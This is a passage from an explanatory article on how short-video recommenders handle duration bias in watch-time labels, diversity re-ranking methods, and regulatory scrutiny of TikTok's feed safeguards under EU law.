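Viewing is also linked to whether people come back, though the correlations at ShareChat were small. Surveys do not always predict this better. *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, found that asking viewers whether a video was worth their time did not improve predictions of whether they returned the next day. This is an argument for viewing signals only if returning is a sign of satisfaction, which is doubtful because people also open apps out of habit.

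A short video that someone finishes in seconds may be exactly what they wanted. A completion label overstates the evidence for this, but a service that assumed every finished short clip was watched on impulse would understate it.

What people say they want is also a biased measure. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell much further without increasing people's exposure to their own side. A feed that could draw on everything available might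 behave differently, because these feeds drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement.

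## Can the viewing signal be corrected for length?

A service can remove most of the advantage that a clip gets just from being short. It can compare each play with other plays of equally long videos, or estimate how long the viewer would have stayed if the video had not ended. Neither approach reliably catches misleading clips, and some versions also discard information about which lengths viewers enjoy.

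### A minimum length

X's ranking score for its "For You" feed includes a predicted reaction called a "video quality view", which has zero weight unless the video is longer than a set minimum, according to the copy of the scoring function in skills.sh's *x algo scoring*. X released the feed's code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The newsletter helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, interprets the minimum as a defence against people who attach a two-second video to a text post to collect the video credit.

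The rule does not correct for differences in length above the minimum. Suppose a service applied a 10-second minimum to a 50% completion label. In the earlier exponential example, where viewers would stay for 20 seconds on average, an 11-second clip would have a 0.76 chance of a positive label and a 60-second video a 0.22 chance. Makers would also have a reason to upload 11-second clips.

How much the rule matters on X depends on the weight, and websites that list X's weights disagree. x-algorithm-six.vercel.app (2026) gives 0.5 for a like, 0.005 for a video quality view and 0.01 for the time someone spends on a post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts time spent at 0.004 per second. If the first list is right, a video certain to earn a quality view gains only as much as it would from one extra percentage point on its predicted chance of a like. Such figures also go out of date. Twitter changed its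 earlier published weights soon after releasing them, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

### Comparing plays of equally long videos

A more thorough correction asks whether a play was long for a video of that length. Zheng and colleagues sort videos into groups one second wide and calculate

watch-time gain = (w − μ) / σ

where w is the watch time of the play, μ is the average watch time in the group and σ is the standard deviation. A gain of 0 means an ordinary play, whatever the video's length. A gain of 1 on a short video counts for more than a gain of 0.5 on a long one, even if the long video collected more seconds.

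Very long plays can distort averages and standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues note that most watch times on Kuaishou are under two minutes but some exceed an hour. Percentiles avoid this problem, which is one reason ShareChat and several other companies have used them. Here, a play's percentile is the share of plays in its group that lasted no longer than it did.

The correction works equally well on watch time and the watch ratio. Among equally long videos, the ratio is watch time divided by a constant, so both measures put the plays in the same order and give the same percentiles. Most of this research set out to correct the bias towards long videos, but the same calculation removes the bias towards short ones.

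Kuaishou's version, D2Q, comes with a causal argument. The engineers behind *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* say that length affects the data in two ways. It affects watch time directly, because a longer video gives people more to watch. It also affects which videos people see, because a service that wants watch time shows long videos more often. The engineers want to keep the direct effect and remove the effect on exposure. The standard method, called backdoor adjustment, estimates watch time separately at each length and then averages:

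E[W | do(U, V)] = Σ P(D = d) × E[W | U, V, D = d]

Here U is the viewer, V the video, W the watch time and D the length, and the sum runs over all lengths d. "Do" means that the service shows this video to this viewer regardless of the video's length.

A real video has only one length, so D2Q replaces the average with an estimate for the video's own length group. The formula therefore motivates the method more than it justifies it. In practice, D2Q works as follows:

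1. Sort all plays by video length and split them into equally large groups.
2. Replace each watch time with its percentile within the group.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict the percentile.
4. Convert the predicted percentile back into seconds, using the watch times in the video's group.

The last step brings back the advantage of long videos. In a group of two-minute videos, the 80th percentile of watch time might be 45 seconds, while in a group of 10-second clips it is about 10 seconds. A service that ranks by the converted watch time still favours long videos, although its model has learned from fairer labels. To remove the advantage from the ranking, the service would have to rank by the percentile and skip step 4.

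The engineers tested D2Q on 1.35 billion plays. They measured how often a model put two plays in the right order by watch time. A model that predicted seconds scored 0.684. A model that predicted percentiles scored 0.708 with videos of all lengths in one group and 0.715 with videos split by length into 30 groups. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from switching to percentiles, before any correction for length. Grouping mattered more for accuracy in seconds. The average error was 28.2 seconds for the model that predicted seconds, 36.5 for percentiles with one group and 26.5 for percentiles with 30 groups. Both measures got slightly worse with 100 groups, because each group had fewer plays from which to estimate percentiles.

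Kuaishou then tried a version of D2Q with 30 groups on 5% of its users, more than 15 million people, for 24 hours. Total watch time was 0.75% higher than with the model that predicted seconds. A typical improvement at the company is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. One day is too short to show whether people would tire of the new mix of videos.

### Thresholds that move with length

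Some ranking systems need yes-or-no labels, and these can also take length into account, as Instagram's relative threshold does. Zhang and colleagues adjust Kuaishou's "effective view" label in a similar way:

label = 1 if w ≥ the median watch time for videos of this length

Their adjusted "long view" label uses the 75th percentile instead of the median. About the same share of plays should pass this threshold at every length, so a model can no longer predict the label from length alone. The team adds two more labels, one using the median for videos with the same features and the other using the median for viewers with the same features. Without these, unpopular videos and inactive users might get almost only negative labels.

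In the five-day test described earlier, length-adjusted percentiles raised watch time by about 1% in both parts of the app. With the three effective-view labels added, the gains were 2.2% and 2.1%. With three long-view labels instead, they were 1.5% and 1.3%. The test added each set of labels as a group, so it does not show how much of the gain came from adjusting for length.

Shisong Tang and colleagues, who proposed the alternative to "finish playing" labels described earlier, also correct the score at prediction time. They treat length as a step through which the video affects viewing.

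Moving thresholds work poorly for very short clips, because too many people finish them. In the exponential example, 61% of viewers finish a 10-second clip. The 75th percentile of watch time is therefore 10 seconds, and all 61% get a positive long-view label. For a 60-second video the 75th percentile is 28 seconds, and only 25% pass. The clip is still more than twice as likely to get a positive label, although the thresholds are designed to treat all lengths alike.

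Percentile labels have the same weakness, because everyone who finishes a clip ties for the top score. Giving tied plays the average of their ranks would equalise the average percentile across lengths but would not help a yes-or-no label. Counting replays would break many of the ties, but replays are hard to interpret.

### Treating a finished video as a cut-off observation

The counterfactual approach starts from these ties. If someone finishes a 10-second clip, the log shows only that T, the time they would have stayed if the clip had been long enough, was at least 10 seconds. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with a method called survival analysis. The team behind *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, from Renmin University of China and Huawei, applies the same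 method to video. In fitting the model:

- a viewer who leaves after w seconds contributes the probability that T equals w;
- a viewer who finishes a video of length D contributes the probability that T is at least D.

Suppose ten people play a 10-second clip. Four leave after 2, 3, 5 and 6 seconds, and six finish. The average watch time in the log is 7.6 seconds. If staying times are exponential, the best estimate of the average T is the total watch time divided by the number of people who left early, which is 76 / 4 = 19 seconds. The logged average is lower only because the clip ended while six people were still watching.

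The team's own model uses an economic argument instead of the exponential curve. A viewer gets less out of each further second of a video but pays the same cost, c, for each one, and leaves when the two are equal. In the team's version, this gives

r = e^(−1 / (c(T + 1)))

where r is the viewer's interest on a scale from 0 to 1 and the engineers choose c. When a viewer leaves early, the model learns to match the value of r for that watch time. When a viewer finishes, the training penalises the model mainly for estimates below the value that the video's length implies.

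The team's tests support the idea. Removing the special treatment of finished plays made the model much worse on WeChat data, where viewers finished 45.5% of plays, but made little difference on public data from Kuaishou, where they finished 17.5%. On the WeChat data, the older methods, D2Q and watch-time gain, put plays in the right order less often than a model that simply predicted seconds watched in two of the three model designs the team tried. With the third design, they did better than it.

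In a week-long live test on a commercial platform with tens of millions of daily users, the counterfactual model raised average watch time by 2.9%. It also beat every other method in nearly all of the team's offline comparisons. However, the ranking tests were not neutral, because the logs contain no direct record of interest and the team defined it using its own theory. Viewers counted as interested if they watched for more than a fixed number of seconds, or finished a video shorter than that.

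The method also assumes that T is unrelated to video length, which the earlier recipe example contradicts. When two people finish the same clip, the method can only use its data about each person to estimate which of them wanted to watch more.

### One comparison under each method

Suppose someone watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and 45 seconds of a 120-second video. Compared with plays of other videos of the same length, the first play is at the 40th percentile and the second at the 80th. For the watch-time gain, assume the average watch time is 9.5 seconds for 10-second videos and 30 seconds for 120-second videos, with standard deviations of 5 and 30 seconds. The counterfactual estimate uses c = 0.1.

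| Measure | 9 of 10 seconds | 45 of 120 seconds | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch ratio | 0.90 | 0.375 | Clip |
| Completion label at 50% | 1 | 0 | Clip |
| Watch time | 9 seconds | 45 seconds | Video |
| Watch-time gain | −0.1 | 0.5 | Video |
| Percentile for its length | 0.40 | 0.80 | Video |
| Median threshold for its length | 0 | 1 | Video |
| Counterfactual interest | 0.37 | 0.80 | Video |

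The watch ratio and the percentile give opposite rankings. The percentile ranking is better supported here, because most people watch more than 9 seconds of such a clip, while only a fifth watch more than 45 seconds of such a video.

But the percentile is unstable for short clips. If the viewer had stayed for one more second, they would have joined the 60% who finish. Without replays, the percentile would jump from 0.40 to 1, putting the clip ahead of the longer video. One more second of the longer video would raise its percentile by less than 0.01. The order can depend on whether someone swiped just before the end, which is almost no evidence of their interest. The counterfactual estimate avoids this jump, going from 0.37 for 9 seconds to "at least 0.40" for a finished clip.

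### Methods published since 2025

One of the two ByteDance models described earlier compares each play with others of the same video, and the other compares it with the same person's plays of similar-length videos. The best-performing live model from Liu and colleagues combines the two resulting percentiles by converting each to a position on a normal curve, adding them, dividing by √2 and converting back. For example, percentiles of 0.6 and 0.8 combine to 0.78.

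On public Kuaishou data, averaging the two sets of predictions gave an average error of about 18.1 seconds, compared with 19.8 for D2Q. In the live test, the combined model raised watch time by 0.32% and the number of days people used the app by 0.03%.

Comparing a play only with other plays of the same video removes the effects of length, popularity and creator, but it also removes differences in quality, because every video then has the same average percentile. If almost everyone abandons a video after 2 seconds, someone who stays for 3 gets a top score. Comparing the play with the viewer's other plays keeps the differences between videos, so the combined score restores some of them.

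In *Invariant Feature Learning for Counterfactual Watch-time Prediction in Video Recommendation*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that sort videos into length groups and then train a single model on all of them. The groups also differ in ways other than length, which can mislead the shared model. They instead add a training penalty that pushes the model to represent videos in the same way across length groups. The penalty could also hide real differences, for example if a service's long videos are mostly news and its short ones mostly jokes.

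An independent retest found less benefit from this method than its inventors did. In *Beyond a Scalar*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran nine existing methods on three public datasets. The table shows the average error in seconds for four of the methods.

| Method | KuaiRec | KuaiRand-1K | WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting seconds directly | 4.45 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| D2Q | 3.96 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
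| Counterfactual watch time | 4.34 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Invariant features | 4.23 | 13.8 | 14.9 |

On the WeChat data, the two newer methods did worse than predicting seconds directly, and D2Q had the lowest error of all nine methods. The counterfactual method had beaten D2Q on WeChat data in its inventors' tests. The retest kept only videos under 60 seconds, and the results for invariant features varied by almost 2 seconds between training runs. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the data and on who implements them.

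The same team's method predicts a whole distribution. It divides plays into four outcomes: leaving before 30% of the video, stopping between 30% and 90%, finishing, and going more than 10% past the end. It passes 27 numbers summarising the distribution to the ranking stage, so engineers can add a new target without retraining the main model. Its average error was 1.9% to 8.5% lower than the best older method's on each dataset.

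The method also did much better at ranking, but that test counted finished and replayed videos as the right answers. Short clips are easier to finish and replay, so a good score does not show that the method is free of length bias. Most of the lead also disappeared when the team gave three older methods the same final ranking layer.

Kuaishou's newest correction is an add-on to its existing watch-time predictor. In *DADF*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this predictor was right on average but overestimated short plays and underestimated long ones. They left it unchanged and trained a second model to produce a multiplier for each prediction. If the predictor outputs 20 seconds and the multiplier is 0.6, the final prediction is 12 seconds. The video's length only determines which of four sub-models handles it.

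The add-on cut the average error on production data by 12.6%. The team states that it does not estimate interest independently of length, although the paper's title calls it a "debiasing" framework. A feed that ranked videos by its output would still favour long ones.

### Clickbait and real preferences

Comparing videos of the same length cannot separate an honest clip from a misleading one if people watch the misleading one longer on average. In the earlier invented example of two 12-second clips, 70 of 100 viewers left the misleading one after 7 seconds, and 40 of 100 finished the honest one. The example assumes everyone else left at once. The table treats these 200 plays as the whole length group and uses the exponential estimate for T.

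| Measure | False promise | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Average watch time | 4.9 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Average percentile | 0.695 | 0.670 |
| Share reaching the group's median | 70% | 40% |
| Estimated average T | 4.9 seconds | 8.0 seconds |

Percentiles and the median threshold both rank the misleading clip first. Watch-time gain does too, because it keeps videos in the same length group in order of average watch time.

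The counterfactual estimate ranks the clips in the right order because it gives extra credit for viewers who stayed to the end. But the maker of the misleading clip can defeat it by cutting the clip to 7 seconds, so that it ends just as viewers realise they have been misled. 70 people then finish, and the estimated T rises to 490 / 30 = 16.3 seconds, compared with 280 / 60 = 4.7 seconds for an honest 7-second clip with 40 finishers. The method assumes that people who finished might have wanted more, but the people who finished the misleading clip did not.

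Corrections can also remove real preferences. Suppose someone skips every short clip and watches most of every documentary. If a service compares each play only with that person's other plays of similar length, about half their plays in each length group score above the median, so the labels no longer show their taste for documentaries. D2Q and watch-time gain compare plays across all viewers, so this person still scores high on long videos and low on short ones.

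Those two methods lose a different kind of information, the preferences that most viewers share. If nearly everyone valued three-minute recipes more than 10-second clips, the average percentile would still be about the same in both groups. D2Q's conversion back to seconds restores the difference, but it also restores the extra watch time that long videos get because they are long. Viewing logs cannot separate the two, because both make watch time rise with length. Showing people randomly chosen videos would remove the recommender's influence on the data but would not solve this problem. A company would need evidence other than viewing to decide how much credit a longer video deserves.

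### From offline gains to live feeds

Large improvements in watch-time prediction have produced small changes in how much time people spend. Kuaishou cut its average error by 12.6%, which raised time spent per device by 0.65% in the main ranking stage, and by 0.24% and 0.20% in the two other places it tested the add-on. A more accurate prediction changes a feed only when it changes the order of the videos, and watch time is one of many terms in the score that sets that order.

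Live results also vary between tests of the same method. In Kuaishou's original test, D2Q's gain over an older YouTube method works out at about 0.56%. When Zhang and colleagues compared the same two methods later, the gain was 0.27% in one part of the app and 0.36% in another.

Better predictions can also change a feed without correcting for length. Gulevskaia and colleagues, who say that their model does not address duration bias, tested it on VK's short-video service for a month, then swapped the groups for two more weeks. In the first month, people whose feeds used the model watched 31.2 videos per session, compared with 28.5 in the other group, while total viewing time was the same. Dislikes fell by 8% and likes barely changed. If the number of sessions also stayed the same, people spent about 8.5% less time on each video. A shift towards shorter videos could explain this, but the published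 results do not include the lengths of the videos shown.

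## Do diversity rules in the feed help?

A diversity rule reduces only the kind of repetition it measures. A rule that varies topics will break up a run of cooking clips, but it won't reduce the advantage of short or misleading videos, because clips on five different topics can all be short and misleading.

Diversity rules usually apply during re-ranking, after the models have scored each video on its own. A fifth cooking clip's score doesn't depend on the four before it, although the viewer may have had enough of cooking by then. Re-ranking compares the candidates with one another and gives up some predicted engagement for variety.

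### Trading score against similarity

Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple rule for this in 1998, for search results and document summaries. They called it maximal marginal relevance. It fills a list one slot at a time and gives each slot to the candidate with the highest

adjusted score = λ × score − (1 − λ) × similarity

Similarity measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the candidate resembles the most similar item already in the list. The company chooses λ. At λ = 1 only the score counts, and lower values penalise repetition more.

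Suppose a feed has five slots and nine candidates, each scored by the predicted chance that the viewer reaches 50% of the video. Seven candidates are short clickbait clips, and viewers pass the halfway point before they notice. The other two are longer, honest videos. Similarity is 1 for two videos on the same topic and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.8, so the penalty for repeating a topic is 0.2.

| Video | Length | Score | Adjusted, slot 1 | Adjusted, later slots | Result |
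|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking A | 9 seconds | 0.80 | 0.64 | – | Slot 1 |
| Cooking B | 10 seconds | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.42 | Left out |
| Cooking C | 8 seconds | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.41 | Left out |
| Football | 11 seconds | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Slot 2 |
| Pets | 10 seconds | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Slot 3 |
| Cars | 12 seconds | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Slot 4 |
| Magic tricks | 9 seconds | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Slot 5 |
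| Cooking lesson | 150 seconds | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Left out |
| Travel film | 180 seconds | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Left out |

Ranking by score alone would have produced three cooking clips, followed by one about football and one about pets, with an average score of 0.76. The rule replaces two of the cooking clips with clips about cars and magic tricks, which lowers the average only to 0.73. The new feed is perfect on a measure of topic diversity, but all five clips are misleading and none is longer than 12 seconds.

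A stricter rule would not change that. The two longer videos stay out of the feed at every λ above zero, because short clips with higher scores already cover five topics.

The result changes only if the rule compares videos by length. Suppose similarity is 1 when two videos are both under a minute or both over it, and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.8, the penalty is still too small to give the cooking lesson the second slot, since it scores 0.28 and cooking B scores 0.42. At λ = 0.6, the lesson takes the slot with 0.21, against 0.07 for cooking B. But the feed then has one video of each length, so every remaining candidate gets the same penalty and the highest scores win again. The final feed is cooking A, the lesson, cooking B, cooking C and football, with only one long video and four of the five about cooking.

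### Judging the whole set

Maximal marginal relevance compares each candidate with only the closest video already chosen. A determinantal point process, a probability model that mathematicians first developed in physics, scores a whole set of videos together. The engineers build a table with one row and one column per candidate. Each video's own entry is its score squared, and the entry for a pair is the product of their scores and their similarity. The model's preference for a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers it. For two videos with scores a and b and similarity s, that is

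a² × b² × (1 − s²)

Two cooking clips with scores of 0.80 and 0.78 and a similarity of 0.9 have a determinant of 0.074. The first cooking clip and the football clip, with scores of 0.80 and 0.74 and a similarity of 0.1, have a determinant of 0.347. The second pair is favoured because its determinant is almost five times as large, although its scores are slightly lower. In larger sets, the determinant also falls when a video's features can be approximated by combining those of several others, even if the video does not closely match any one of them.

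There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 videos from 100, so instead of comparing every set, services build the list one video at a time, adding whichever video increases the determinant most.

In 2018, Mark Wilhelm and colleagues at Google described using this method on YouTube's homepage. They trained the model on examples of users' preferences instead of fixing its settings by hand. In tests on live traffic, they reported substantial short-term and long-term increases in user satisfaction. They also warned that recommendations can easily seem worse if the model's definition of diversity differs from the viewers'.

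The YouTube result is old, and it comes from a homepage where people chose from thumbnails. A redundant thumbnail takes only a glance to skip. In an autoplay feed, a redundant video takes up a slot and starts playing, so variety could matter more there, but this test can't show that it does. The method would also treat length the same way as the rule in the nine-video example. If the similarities describe topics, five short clips on five topics get the highest determinant.

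### Keeping a viewer's past mix

Calibration uses the viewer's own history to decide how much variety a list needs. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, set out the method in 2018. If someone has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, about 30% of their recommendations should be action films, even if romance films would win every slot on score. The re-ranking step subtracts a penalty that grows as the list moves away from that mix:

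penalty = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is a category's share of the viewer's history, q is its share of the list, and the sum runs over the categories. For this viewer, a list of nine romance films and one action film has a penalty of 0.15. With eight and two it is 0.03, and with seven and three it is zero.

A company could calibrate by length in the same way, treating short and long videos as the two categories. Someone who mostly enjoys 10-second jokes would keep getting them, and someone who likes documentaries would get some documentaries. However, the viewing history used for calibration reflects what a previous feed showed. In the earlier retraining example, a completion-driven feed gave short clips 87% of plays after five updates. Calibrating to that history would stop their share from growing, but it would also keep it at 87%.

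The result of calibration also depends on whether it counts plays or viewing time. Suppose a person finishes ninety 10-second clips and ten 2-minute videos. The short clips make up 90% of their plays but 43% of their viewing time. Calibrating by plays would give long videos one slot in ten, while calibrating by time would aim to give them more than half of the minutes.

### Quotas, including by length

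Companies can also enforce variety in the feed with hard limits, such as "no two neighbouring videos with the same sound", the kind of check TikTok describes. These limits are easy to explain and audit because anyone who has the list of videos can see whether it follows them.

For the nine candidates above, a service might allow at most two videos per topic and at most three under a minute. If it simply takes the best-scoring video that the limits allow at each step, it picks cooking A, cooking B, football and the travel film, and then has no valid fifth video. The only long video left is a third cooking video, and everything else is short. The service has to search for the best combination that fits all the limits, which is cooking A, football, pets, the cooking lesson and the travel film.

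That feed has an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.76 for ranking by score alone, a loss of 23% in predicted completions. But the company would be measuring that loss with the same label that gave the short clips their high scores. Even if the viewer would have been happier with the lesson than with a second misleading clip, the feed would still fail a test that counts completions.

A length quota has other weaknesses:

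- The score still decides which long videos fill the reserved slots. With a completion label, videos just over a minute long would tend to win them.
- A misleading 2-minute video counts towards the quota as much as an honest one does.
- Someone who really does prefer short clips gets longer videos anyway.

Reserving feed slots for long videos helps mainly by letting the service collect plays of them, which a completion-driven feed lacks. These slots would work better if the service filled them using a length-adjusted score. Reducing clickbait would take a different rule, such as a limit on videos that a classifier marks as misleading or that viewers often reject. That limit would be only as good as the classifier or the viewer rejections it relies on.

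### Does variety raise or lower use?

In a study published in 2005, Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and colleagues gave more than 2,100 people lists of book recommendations. Spreading the lists over more topics made them less accurate on average, but people were more satisfied with them, particularly when the lists came from a common method that recommends items similar to those a person already liked.

A randomised experiment at Spotify suggests that recommendations can increase listening while reducing its diversity. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), David Holtz and colleagues gave one group personalised podcast recommendations and another group popular podcasts. Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by about 29% and lowered the diversity of each person's streams by about 12%.

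These results are compatible, because Ziegler's team added variety to lists that were already personalised, while Spotify compared personalised lists with general ones. Too much variety can fill a feed with videos that don't suit the viewer, too little can make it repetitive, and the best amount probably lies in between. A rise in streams also doesn't show that people were more satisfied.

Another Spotify paper from 2020, by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, found that people with more diverse listening were more likely to keep using the service and to become paying subscribers. This correlation may not be causal, because people who love music may both explore more and stay longer whatever the service recommends.

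None of these experiments varied the length of videos in an autoplay feed. TikTok has run a very large test of a diversity safeguard, but for a narrower purpose, and has not published the results.

### TikTok's dispersion of repeated themes

TikTok's "dispersion" models stop its feed from showing one video after another on certain themes, such as sadness or extreme dieting, that don't break its rules but may harm people who see them repeatedly. Ordinary topic diversity is meant to keep the feed from getting dull, as it would with twenty football clips in a row. Dispersion is for cases like twenty clips about hopelessness, which may do harm together even if each is acceptable by itself. It doesn't address video length, since a video about hopelessness can last 8 seconds or 3 minutes.

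Diversity rules also depend on choosing the right property to vary. A rule based on broad topics could class a breakup song, a gym diary and a "what I eat in a day" video as music, sport and food, and allow all three. Together, though, they might make someone already unhappy with their body feel worse. Dispersing such videos requires models that recognise the theme they share.

TikTok has published little about how strict its rule is. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 risk report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In the report, TikTok states only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", without giving how much repetition it tolerates.

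TikTok rated the risk in this area as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The report supports the lower rating with figures on the removal of videos that broke TikTok's rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so, as Isola points out, those figures don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also contains little about what users saw after a first video on such a theme, so outsiders can't tell whether dispersion halved the repetition or barely reduced it.

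### The users without the safeguard

A confidential TikTok document from 2023 describes a comparison that could have shown whether diversity rules help. Bloomberg Businessweek reported on the document in August 2026, after TikTok had handed it over in litigation and a court had sealed it. According to Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, TikTok switched off a safeguard against runs of harmful content for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, and used them as a control group. The safeguard, which the document calls "filter bubble prevention", has the same aim as dispersion but dates from early 2022, so TikTok may have changed the method since.

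Companies often keep a small group on the old version of a product to measure what a new feature does. TikTok wanted to know how the safeguard affected its main metrics, including the number of people who opened the app each day. The document describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact".

The group included minors, one of whom was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok assigned him to the group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had viewed in the last two weeks of his life, according to a letter from two US senators that Senator Blackburn's office published. The review found that 73% contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles. The document states that the prevention measures "did not take effect on this user by design".

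One account's history can't show how much difference the safeguard would have made. Measuring that would require comparing how often the whole control group and the other 90% of users saw such themes. The reporting on the document includes neither that comparison nor what happened to daily use.

Someone who watches 7,563 videos in two weeks sees about 540 a day. If a diversity rule let through one distressing video in ten, that person would still see 54 of them a day. A limit on the share of distressing videos in a feed therefore protects the heaviest viewers least, and a limit on the number per day would protect them better.

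TikTok did not respond to a request for comment on the senators' letter. In an earlier statement to Businessweek, it said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules.

New York's attorney general has made related allegations about Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting one's recommendations, in a lawsuit whose details a court unsealed on 7 October 2026. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* reports that in three experiments in 2023, TikTok assigned users more than 63,000 times to groups that received a version that did nothing. The company then compared these groups with users who had the working tool on time spent and advertising revenue. The complaint also alleges that the working version reset recommendations for only 200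 videos before the user's old history began to count again.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. According to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*, a spokesperson said that TikTok, like most companies, regularly tests new features, and that the lawsuit mischaracterises how Algo Refresh works. The reports give no results for use or revenue.

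### The European Commission's preliminary findings

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the act. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission argues that when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image, this repetition can harm mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

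StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok* quotes much of the Commission's press release in Romanian. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok did not properly assess how its algorithm could lead people into "rabbit holes", and its existing safeguards were not effective. The Commission found that the diversity measures do not reduce similar recommendations enough, which does not mean they have no effect.

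Dispersion can reduce exposure to distressing videos and still leave too much of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user would see 60 distressing videos in every 100 without dispersion and 30 with it. Dispersion would have halved the exposure, but a regulator could still reasonably call the result inadequate. That finding would be a better reason to tighten the limit than to abandon diversity rules.

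The Commission has published less about its evidence. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports from a briefing that officials obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design to analyse about 20,000 videos. The officials chose legal videos that complied with TikTok's rules, including trends such as "SkinnyTok". They kept the testing methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them.

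Without those methods, the figure of 20,000 is hard to interpret, because much depends on how many accounts the videos came from. The Commission also has not published how often the feed repeated a theme with and without TikTok's safeguards.

Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "Not Interested" stops working after a while. The independent TikTok audit described earlier supports the second point, as renewed watching sometimes outweighed the button. The Commission's explanation is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's stated wish to see less of something.

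The Commission therefore wants more than better dispersion. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the changes include easier-to-find controls and regular tests of the algorithm, as well as the shift from viewing time to stated preferences mentioned earlier. A feed without viewing time would lose the bias towards long videos that comes from counting seconds and, presumably, the bias towards short ones that comes from counting completions. It is unclear from the published summaries whether TikTok could keep a completion label.

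The case is about repeated harmful themes. The Commission has not accused TikTok of favouring short videos, and a feed of only 3-minute clips could break the law in the same way.

TikTok rejects the findings. A spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, in a statement reproduced in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The statement gives no figures on how often users see repeated themes, which would be the most direct reply.

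The findings are not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The officials acknowledged that other platforms also push people into rabbit holes but declined to discuss any of them.

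### A proposed limit for children's feeds

Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired part of a proposed EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would restrict children's access to social media and regulate the design of the services they use. It is separate from the US KIDS Act bill, which the House of Representatives passed in June.

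Accounts of the recommendation rule differ. Martin describes a ban on relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform could satisfy that version by adding one stated preference to a score that viewing time still dominated. The text that Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, summarises is stricter. Under Article 10, a recommender for minors would have to:

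- give primary weight to preferences that the user has stated explicitly;
- switch off by default any recommendations driven by implicit signals from the minor's behaviour;
- use no personal data collected outside the service;
- avoid suggesting content that poses a risk to the minor, including where the risk comes from seeing such content repeatedly.

The last duty comes close to legally requiring dispersion. It applies to repetition as well as individual videos, so it covers the gap that TikTok's removal figures leave. The second duty would remove watch time and completion from a minor's feed unless someone turned them back on. Providers would also have to evaluate their systems using measures of quality, safety and mental health, which could show whether a diversity rule had worked.

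The rules could also affect adults. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the design duties apply by default unless the provider has confirmed through an age check that the user is over 18. An adult who had not completed an age check would get the feed designed for minors.

The proposal could change considerably before it becomes law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. If the stricter version passes, platforms will have to rank videos for many young people using what those users say they want, although such signals are scarce.

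## Can a recommender aim at lasting satisfaction instead?

A recommender can get closer to lasting satisfaction in two ways. The service can ask a small sample of viewers what they thought of a video and predict everyone else's answers, or it can adjust its ranking according to whether people come back. Companies report gains from both in live tests, but survey answers are scarce, and people can return to an app out of habit rather than satisfaction.

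### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. The company therefore gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day answers at most three or four times a year.

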